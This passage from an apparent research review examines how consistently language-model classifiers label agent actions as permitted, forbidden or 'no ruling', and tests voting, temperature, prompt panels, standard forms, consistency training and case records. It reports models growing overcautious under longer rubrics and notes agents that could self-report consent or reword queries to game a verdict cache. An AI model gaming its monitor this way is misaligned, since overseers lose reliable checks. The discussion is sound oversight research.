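Opus flipped far more often on borderline conditions than on controls in both tests. GPT-4o did so only with the templates, and Sonnet only with the paraphrases. Llama's results do not support Rhodes's claim that every model becomes unstable under at least one type of rewording. With templates, Llama flipped more often on the controls, and its six-point difference with paraphrases could easily be chance, since there were only 48 controls.

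GPT-4o's consistency under paraphrase may also be weak evidence that it understood the rules. Rhodes attributes the consistency to the model's tendency to answer "judgment" almost every time, which the templates disrupted. A tester who used only paraphrases would have mistaken this tendency for stable understanding.

Ordinary variation between runs probably explains little of the effect. When Rhodes repeated the original test months later, GPT-4o gave the same label 97.2% of the time, Opus 99.0% and Llama 99.4%. Even if all of GPT-4o's changes had been on borderline conditions, only about 10% of those conditions would have changed label. The comparison is rough because a flip rate rises with the number of wordings tested, and Rhodes does not specify that number.

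He argues that the disagreement is a defect rather than a sensible response to ambiguity, partly because the models contradicted each other confidently instead of hedging. But the instructions had banned hedging, so the apparent confidence is weak evidence of a defect. The flips were also concentrated in borderline conditions, as the toy model with two boundaries would predict for questions that really are close. The results are more useful as a warning about relying on a single label, since an operator who saw only one wording would not know that the label could change with another.

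### Agreement through caution

Rhodes tested whether the models disagreed because the instructions were too vague, using a longer rubric that added a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. The share of conditions without a unanimous label fell from 65% to 34% on the AI Act and from 52% to 32% on FINRA's guidance.

The longer rubric led the models to agree unanimously on 71 regulatory conditions that had previously divided them. Their unanimous answers matched the reference label on 58% of these conditions, up from 49% for a majority vote under the original rubric, but answering "checkable" every time would have scored 75%. The models were right 89% of the time on conditions where they had already agreed under the original rubric, though those conditions were probably easier.

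In 29 of the 30 errors, the models chose judgment where a program would have sufficed. Their agreement had increased largely because they had all become more cautious. Detailed instructions could likewise make a conduct classifier more consistent by causing it to return "no ruling" more often on cases that the rules settle.

The choice of examples also mattered. Rhodes replaced the eight worked examples with eight equally correct ones and changed nothing else. Based on his figures, the new version produced unanimity on about 58 previously contested conditions, about 50 of which were among the earlier 71. Its consensus was right 76% of the time. An operator who adds a few sample rulings to a classifier's instructions may therefore be unintentionally deciding which borderline questions get a consistent answer.

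On the credit agent's rules, the longer rubric left the contested share at 33%, although 12 conditions became contested and 12 others became unanimous. When the original rubric was rewritten in a shorter form with no added guidance, overall disagreement across the whole set also changed little, but individual models changed between 7% and 16% of their labels.

### COVER

Rhodes proposes a procedure called COVER, short for "corroborate-then-verify", which does not rely on a model's label to decide whether a condition is checkable. It works roughly as follows:

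1. Several models label the condition. Those that all of them call checkable go to the front of the queue.
2. A model writes a check, consisting of named facts to read from the record of an action and a rule for combining them.
3. The procedure rejects any check that merely restates the condition as a single yes-or-no fact.
4. The facts must come from fields that the agent cannot write itself.
5. Changing a fact must be able to change the result, and neutral rewording of the record should not.
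6. If the check fails any of these tests, the condition goes to a judge permanently.

The fourth step deals with "customer_consent_logged". A program can easily read that field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would only confirm that the agent claims to have had consent. In the supplier example, a check for a conviction would need to read a court register that the purchasing agent cannot edit.

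Of the credit agent's 73 rules, 41 were accepted as checkable when the models had to agree unanimously, and 7 of these were wrong. COVER accepted 20, with 3 wrong. Its precision was therefore 85%, compared with 83% for unanimity and 67% for accepting every rule. With only 20 rules accepted, COVER's 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%, so the test does not establish that it is more precise than either alternative. Rhodes acknowledges that COVER missed his target, which was to beat unanimity while automating a similar number of rules. He ran it on 36 synthetic records instead of real actions.

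Two approaches he tried are relevant to anyone who treats consistency as evidence of correctness. He first accepted a check if its results matched a reference model's. This identified checks that reproduced the reference model's verdicts, but it did not identify which conditions were checkable, since the reference model could share the other models' mistakes.

He then had a model read each fact five times at a temperature of 1, expecting readings that involved judgment to vary more. On the 20 conditions that reached this test, variation did no better than chance at distinguishing readings that involved judgment from those that didn't. For example, whether the agent had "given restructuring advice" is a matter of judgment, but the model read it the same way every time. The result is uncertain because the test was small and the required output format may have suppressed variation. If it holds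 more widely, repeating a question will often fail to show that the answer depends on interpretation.

A language model assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text, so the accuracy figures for that text partly measure agreement with another model. Rhodes also compared the models with one person's labels for 53 whole FINRA rules. Agreement between models was again low, with kappas of 0.34 to 0.48, but all the models leaned towards under-claiming. The finding that models err in opposite directions may therefore depend on splitting rules into separate conditions.

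Most of the models are also old. Rhodes added a small reasoning model, with 14 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model over-claimed on 92% of the credit agent's rules that needed judgment, but results from a model this small are weak evidence about current frontier systems. Rhodes works for Confidential Core AI, which may have a commercial interest in this kind of verification, although he reports several results that count against his predictions.

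### Ordinary meaning

US judges often interpret a legal term by asking how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it, and some have begun to consult chatbots. According to The Decoder, Judge Kevin Newsom asked GPT, Claude and Gemini ten times what "physically restrained" means and got consistent definitions. That suggests the answers are stable for one wording, but another judge might have worded the question differently.

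Jonathan Choi tested how paraphrasing affects models' answers to legal questions in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. He used Claude 3.5 to write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes from earlier work by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who had favoured using models for interpretation. He then compared the probabilities that models gave to the two possible answers. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his results as showing that the answers were considerably sensitive to the prompt across models, training methods and ways of processing the output.

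Choi's measure differs from a flip rate because a probability can vary widely across paraphrases, say between 0.6 and 0.9, without changing the preferred answer. Purushothama and colleagues add that some of his paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so some of the variation may have been a reasonable response to a different question. Five disputes are also too few to show how common the problem is in contracts.

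Purushothama and colleagues used 138 insurance scenarios and varied only the question. In one scenario, a car insurance policy covers accessories in or on the car, and a minor accident damages a GPS system in the car. The question was whether the claim was covered, based on how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory". Its nine forms included "yes or no", "no or yes", a negated version, requests to agree or disagree with a statement, and lettered options in either order. The researchers compared the models' probabilities for the possible first words of the reply, so sampling added no randomness.

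The verdict was the same for all nine forms in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, across 15 models. The table gives this result and pairwise disagreement, calculated from the published counts. The five simpler forms exclude the four that most often produced a minority answer.

| Result | All 15 models | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on all nine forms | 0.4% | 0% | 4% |
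| Disagreement between two of the nine forms | 47% | 44% | 31% |
| Same verdict on all five simpler forms | 34% | 15% | 67% |
| Disagreement between two of the five forms | 31% | 37% | 14% |

GPT-4 changed its verdict at least once on 96% of the scenarios, but two randomly chosen forms of the question produced different verdicts only 31% of the time. Two of the simpler forms produced opposite verdicts about one time in seven. The figures for these forms somewhat overstate GPT-4's consistency, because the researchers chose which forms to exclude after seeing the results.

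Some of the disagreement probably has little to do with interpreting insurance contracts. A model that always answers "yes" and always picks the same letter would split its verdicts five to four in every scenario, because some forms of the question ask whether the person is *not* covered. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model split this way on 129 of the 138 scenarios. A classifier that names its verdict directly should avoid much, but not all, of this problem.

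### Comparison with human readers

The scenarios came from an earlier study in which about 30 people judged each one. The people could answer "yes", "no" or "can't decide", but the models had only two verdicts. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model would have abstained where people were undecided. A useful test would add a third verdict and compare how often the models chose it with how often people chose "can't decide".

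With the plain "yes or no" question, GPT-4's probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people considered a claim covered. With the best possible cutoff, they predicted the human majority 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Among the other models, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct did best, explaining 52%, and most of the smaller ones did far worse. In one scenario, a bathtub full of paint cracks and damages the house. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people considered the claim covered.

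Nearly all of these models were small or had little training beyond instruction tuning, and GPT-4 is now old. Purushothama and two colleagues' later work is not covered here in detail, but Purushothama and colleagues report that a follow-up study by Petersen and two members of their group found GPT-5 with reasoning relatively robust to changes in the question, though its answers still did not match human judgments well. Reasoning may therefore improve stability without making the interpretation more accurate. On a related task, *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* reports that reasoning models could become worse at classifying clauses in German employment contracts as legal or illegal, which it calls "overthinking".

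People also disagree with one another, and a model's answers may not reflect this. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and models 25 questions about what is reasonable, a typical legal standard. The models' answers generally resembled people's but were more uniform, and they appeared more favourable to governments and corporations. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's rating exceeded a person's in about 94% of comparisons. Such uniformity could make a conduct classifier look stable on questions where the community is divided and "no ruling" would be more accurate.

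### When the rest of the text fills the gap

Language models can sometimes recover what a document leaves out. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked lay readers, practising lawyers and language models to predict it. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, compared with 59% for lawyers and 88% for models. Different models, given different prompts, kept returning the same answer.

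This suggests that "no ruling" is sometimes too cautious, because the rest of the rules may show what the drafters wanted. But the parties in the experiment had agreed on every missing term, so there was a known answer. The retailer may never have considered accusations on social media, so there may be no unstated rule to recover.

Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals are structured, and one third from the particular contract. Where the parties had chosen an unusual term, accuracy fell to about 60%. A classifier might similarly resolve the supplier case by assuming this retailer wants what most retailers want. It could then answer "permitted" to every wording of the question, even though the retailer had never decided whether accusations were enough.

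## Tests of ways to make abstention steadier

Rhodes's longer instructions made models agree more often, largely by making them more cautious. An operator can also keep the same instructions and change how it collects verdicts, most simply by asking the classifier each question several times and returning the most common verdict.

### Majority voting

Suppose a service takes five draws and returns "no ruling" if at least three of them abstain. With an abstention propensity of *p*, the probability of this is

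$$
p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2
$$

This gives 68% for a propensity of 0.6 and 99% for a propensity of 0.9.

| Abstention propensity | "No ruling" after 5 votes | "No ruling" after 25 votes | Two askers disagree, one draw each | Two askers disagree, 5 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32% | 15% | 48% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 85% | 48% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 94% | over 99% | 32% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 99% | over 99% | 18% | 2% |

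Voting helps most where the classifier was already fairly steady. If the classifier abstains with probability 0.6, taking five votes barely reduces how often two agents disagree about whether a ruling exists. If that probability is below one half, voting makes abstention rarer, which is harmful when "no ruling" is the right verdict.

Five draws can also split two, two and one among the three verdicts. If the classifier answers "no ruling" 60% of the time, "permitted" 30% and "forbidden" 10%, this happens in about 15% of votes. An operator who treats such splits as "no ruling" raises the abstention rate from 68% to 83% without changing the model.

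Voting fails when the wording causes the instability. Suppose one wording of the supplier question has a propensity of 0.8 and another has 0.2. With five votes, the result is "no ruling" 94% of the time for the first wording and 6% for the second. Two agents using different wordings would disagree 68% of the time with single draws, 89% with five votes each, and almost always with 25. More votes make each wording's answer more consistent, so an agent that rechecks its own wording will see no sign of the disagreement.

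Taking five votes requires five times as many queries. This adds little delay if the service sends the queries all at once. The service can instead send them one at a time and stop when three responses agree on whether to abstain. This takes 3.3 queries on average when the propensity to abstain is 0.9 and 4.1 when it is 0.6, but the agent has to wait for each response in turn.

### Lower temperature

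Lowering the temperature also makes repeated answers agree, and it requires no extra queries. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* on models that judge which of two answers is better. They used 40 questions, 48 wordings of the judging instructions and both orders of the two answers, with four calls for each combination.

Lowering Qwen3.6-27B's temperature from 1 to 0 cut the probability of disagreement between two calls with the same wording and answer order from 35% to under 1%. Disagreement due to wording, corrected for chance, rose from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points, and disagreement due to answer order rose from 5.5 to 17.8. Overall disagreement still fell from 43% to 29%, but nearly all that remained was systematic, so more votes on one wording and order would not have removed it. Gemma 4 31B's results changed in the same direction,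 but by less.

The reason is similar to the problem with voting. If one wording makes "no ruling" slightly more likely and another makes "permitted" slightly more likely, both produce a mixture of answers at a high temperature, but at temperature zero each produces only its more likely answer.

### Panels of different prompts

A panel puts the question to the model in several wordings and abstains if the answers conflict. Feng and colleagues tested panels of four calls. In one design, each panel used two prompts, each with the answers in both orders, and chose an answer only if it got more votes than any other outcome. They compared four sets of six prompts on 152 questions with known answers, running 64 panels per question for each set. The table covers the two-prompt design, but a second design with four prompts per panel gave similar results.

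| Prompts in the panel | Coverage | Accuracy when it chose | Two-two ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 70.47% | 70.97% | 27.88% |
| Rubrics | 68.16% | 71.24% | 28.47% |
| Comparison procedures | 69.46% | 70.28% | 26.53% |
| Worked examples | 60.66% | 71.95% | 36.85% |

Replacing paraphrases with worked examples cut coverage by 9.8 points, 9.0 of which came from two-two ties. The abstention rate therefore depends on the panel's make-up, even when the model and questions stay the same. Per 100 questions, the panel gave about 6.4 fewer right answers and 3.5 fewer wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile only if an abstention is less than about 35% as bad as a wrong answer (uncertainty range 8% to 62%). The comparison was exploratory and used only one model.

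With worked examples, the exact wording hardly mattered, but the judge favoured the answer in a certain position more often. If position decides every vote, a four-call panel that shows each answer first in half of its calls splits two-two and abstains. In the temperature-0 experiments, all four calls picked the answer shown first in 905 of Qwen's 929 two-two ties. These abstentions resulted from position bias, so they are weak evidence about whether the question was hard. A conduct panel that swaps "permitted" and "forbidden" in its list of options could abstain for the same reason.

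Abstaining when members disagree can also be unsteady. If four members each answer "permitted" or "forbidden" with equal probability, a rule that abstains on two-two splits would abstain only 37.5% of the time, despite the high uncertainty. A rule that requires unanimity would abstain 87.5% of the time, but it would also abstain 34% of the time when each member answers "permitted" with a probability of 0.9. Neither rule would trigger abstention if all four members confidently filled a gap in the retailer's rules the same way.

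A panel needs four times as many calls as a single query and is not always more accurate. On 120 new questions, Feng and colleagues used earlier measurements to choose between a single call and a panel. Across five settings, their choices were on average 5.89 points more accurate than the opposite choices. The single call did better in some settings because a panel that ties gets no credit for the right answers among its votes.

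### Variation as a signal to abstain

A service can abstain when a model's answers to a repeated question vary, rather than taking a majority vote. In *When Models Hesitate*, a paper for a student workshop, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) asked four models 130 questions five times each at a temperature of 0.7. The questions covered school mathematics, academic multiple choice, and instructions with a checkable constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. The system answered only if all five answers agreed.

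The filter, which required all five draws to agree, gave an answer 81.0% of the time, and 90.5% of those answers were right. Always giving the majority answer was right about 81% of the time. In the 99 cases where the draws disagreed, the filter withheld 61 wrong majority answers and 38 right ones. It let through another 40 wrong answers because all five draws agreed on them. Allowing one draw to disagree raised coverage to 94.2% but lowered accuracy to 84.2%.

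The experiment measured accuracy, and a filter that improves accuracy may still abstain on different questions each time it runs. If a classifier answers "permitted" 90% of the time, all five draws will be "permitted" only 59% of the time. Two agents that each used the filter would then disagree almost half the time about whether a ruling exists, compared with 18% of the time if each had asked once. To make the filter steady, the operator would have to run the five draws once per question and give everyone the result.

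### Standard question forms

If wording causes the trouble, the operator could stop accepting free text and have agents fill in a form. For the supplier question it might look like this:

| Field | Original question and its two paraphrases | Near-variant |
|---|---|---|
| Planned action | Stop buying from a supplier | Stop buying from a supplier |
| Alleged wrong | Not paying taxes | Not paying taxes |
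| Evidence | Accusations on social media | Court judgment |
| Court | None | Lower court |

Agents that fill in the form identically send identical text, so their wording can no longer affect the verdict. This is still only a proposal for conduct classifiers, but a related method has been tested. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method in which a small model rewrites each query so that the main model handles it better. The method improved accuracy on several kinds of question, but that doesn't show that it makes abstention steadier.

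Putting requests in a standard form does not stop a model's decisions from varying between samples. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash requests for refunds and similar benefits, each written as a short fact sheet beside numbered rules. Across four samples at a temperature of 1, the model both approved and denied 65 (21%) of the 310 requests written to be borderline. It had to approve or deny, so the experiment does not show how consistently it would have used a third option, such as abstaining.

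The agent also has to decide what to enter. One agent might put "not paying taxes" under "proven wrong" and another under "alleged wrong", and the classifier would correctly give them different verdicts. Fields with fixed choices make such errors easier to see, but they leave out facts that nobody anticipated. A form needs no extra query if the agent completes it, or one if another model translates free text into it. An agent whose case doesn't fit the form loses coverage.

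### Training for consistency

An operator that controls the model can train it to give the same answer to every paraphrase. The test closest to a conduct classifier is *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), which used six guard models that label a chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe. The training didn't require labelled replies. For each reply, Pinneri and Louizos generated a set of paraphrases, calculated one target score for the set, and trained the model to move each paraphrase's score towards it.

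| Guard model | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard, 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| LLaMA Guard, 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

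After training, the smaller ShieldGemma was the steadiest of the six models, but it was right less than half the time on a task with two labels. The flip rates give equal weight to replies the model scored as clearly safe, clearly unsafe or ambiguous, although clearly safe replies hardly ever flipped. Ambiguous replies, which most resemble borderline conduct questions, flipped about 30% of the time after training, down from 52% for the larger models and 59% for the smaller ones.

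Pinneri and Louizos also tested the models on styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, and concluded that the improvements held for these styles too. The results were less encouraging for the larger Granite model, whose flip rate fell from 20% to 17% on clearly unsafe replies but rose from 19% to 27% on clearly safe ones and rose slightly on ambiguous ones.

The choice of target matters because a model can become consistent by ignoring the question. When Pinneri and Louizos used the average score of each set of paraphrases as the target, flips became very rare in some models, apparently because the models leaned towards calling everything safe, and accuracy fell. A target that depended on how the scores were spread worked better. For example, if a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, the target stayed near the less safe majority. In *Mechanistically Guided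 LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model trained only to answer paraphrases alike learned to give every question the same answer, such as "Yes". Adding a penalty for wrong answers prevented this.

To keep a conduct classifier from settling on "no ruling" for everything, its training would need near-variants with different correct verdicts.

Hejabi and colleagues train a model on the majority answer across several prompt formats, skipping any question without a strict majority. Averaged over 11 datasets, agreement between formats rose by 11.62% and a standard measure of accuracy by 8.94%. A model trained on one dataset also gave more consistent answers on another in 64 of 80 combinations. The method is limited for abstention because the model learns nothing from questions where no verdict has a majority. If most wordings of a question wrongly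 get "permitted", the model learns to give that answer every time, which would make an occasional mistake in the supplier case a consistent one.

Other work on consistency training has focused on different problems. *Position* (2026) proposes consistency across paraphrases as a training goal. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) notes that earlier experiments covered only sycophancy and jailbreaks, and adds four more problems. Neither paper offers evidence that the training makes models repeat correct abstentions.

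Consistency does not seem to accompany good judgment reliably, which makes it a less attractive target. In a preliminary experiment, Oesterheld had models rate critiques on philosophical and similar topics, then rate 398 reworded critiques. He divided each inconsistency score by how much the ratings varied overall, because a model that rates everything alike would otherwise look perfectly consistent. Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and poor judging was 0.38, after he removed one outlier. It was 0.24 across 116 combinations of prompt and temperature for GPT-5 Nano, and 0.03 in a similar test of Claude Haiku 3.

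Another method adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers, pushing it towards abstention. *Dr. No* (2026) applies this to models that answer questions about images. A score that balances performance on answerable and unanswerable questions rose by 3.3 to 3.6 points, whichever phrase the prompt used for "unanswerable". The test reworded that phrase but not the questions, so it does not show whether a model would still abstain if the questions were reworded.

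These methods add no queries or noticeable delay once the model is in use. Before then, the operator has to make and check paraphrases and train the model, and it has to repeat this work whenever it changes models. A retailer that rents a closed model may be unable to use these methods. The loss of coverage depends on the training target, so the operator should measure it on questions that the rules answer.

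### A public record of past rulings

A service could also save each "no ruling" in a public record and check it before answering a new question. If the same question is already in the record, everyone who asks it gets the stored verdict, even if the model would now answer differently. Unlike the IRS's published no-ruling lists, which name subjects in advance, the record would grow from individual cases.

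The hard part is then deciding whether two questions are the same. Systems called semantic caches already do this to save money. They turn each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and reuse a stored answer if a new question's numbers are close enough to those of an earlier one. Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, checked such matches on two large collections of questions. With a loose threshold, the cache found a match for 51–60% of questions, but a judge model rated the old answer adequate for only 2.1–3.9% of the sampled matches. When they used the same threshold with a different program to produce the numbers, the cache found a match for every question.

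A stricter threshold would remove many false matches. But the near-variant with a court ruling looks more like the original supplier question than one of the paraphrases does, so a cache could still return "no ruling" for the near-variant and miss that paraphrase.

Checking specific details of a question works better than relying on similarity alone. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a cache for business data that compares the entities, intent and any negation in two questions before it reuses an answer. In a test of 200 queries, the cache recognised 47 of 54 true paraphrases and accepted none of the 146 non-matches. Similarity alone would have accepted all 146. The researchers had expanded the queries from only 50 handwritten seeds, so the absence of false matches is weaker evidence than it seems. The seven missed paraphrases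 went through the full system, which does little harm in that setting. If a conduct classifier missed a match, it would generate a new answer that might contradict the recorded one.

Some caches are designed to keep wrong matches below a limit that the operator chooses. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) explains that these caches learn from the questions they pass on to the model, by comparing its new answer with the stored one. The guarantee of one such system, vCache, assumes that queries arrive independently from an unchanging mix and that correctness depends on similarity in a particular way. An agent that rewords its question until it matches a favourable entry breaks the first assumption. A classifier that gives inconsistent answers also makes the comparison unreliable, because its new answer may differ from a stored one that was right.

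Standard forms would make matching easier because the service could compare the evidence field directly, though someone would still have to decide which fields matter under the rules. The service should also decide each verdict carefully before storing it, perhaps by sampling the model many times and having a person approve the result.

The service can also give the classifier similar past cases and have it classify the new one, instead of reusing a verdict. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) tested this approach with five groups and communities. In four of the five, decisions based on past cases were more accurate than decisions based on general rules, by 16.0 to 23.3 points for people and 20.8 to 32.9 points for language models.

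Those gains depend on trustworthy records, because one wrong entry could affect the answers to many similar requests. Yao and colleagues showed models three past cases beside each borderline request. When the cases were near-copies of the request, changing their recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by about 30 to 55 points, depending on the model and the policies. In a separate run with DeepSeek, the effect was 43 points for near-copies of the request and 9 points for near-copies of another request under the same policy.

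The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the cases were shown without decisions, DeepSeek approved the new request 26 points less often after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weaker beside stronger ones. If a classifier saw the court-ruling case next to the supplier question, the recorded "permitted" might push it toward the same verdict, while the conviction in that case might make the lack of one behind the accusations more noticeable. None of the recorded decisions was "no ruling", so the experiment doesn't show how strongly a past abstention would affect the verdict.

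Yao and colleagues also had a model decide each past case again before showing it, in case the record was wrong. When they reversed a random quarter of the records, this check reduced their main measure of the resulting shift by an estimated 31–50%. The reduction was smaller than the planned 70% and could have been due to chance. An additional analysis that separated the effect of the wrong records from the checker's own mistakes was more favourable. Even with correct records and no rechecking, DeepSeek changed 14.7% of its decisions when the researchers repeated the same task, so showing past cases does not guarantee steady decisions.

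Reusing a stored verdict saves a query and is usually faster than asking the model. Showing the model past cases still takes a query with a longer prompt, and rechecking three of those cases can add three more queries. People also have to remove stored entries when the rules change, or a question that a new rule settles will keep getting "no ruling".
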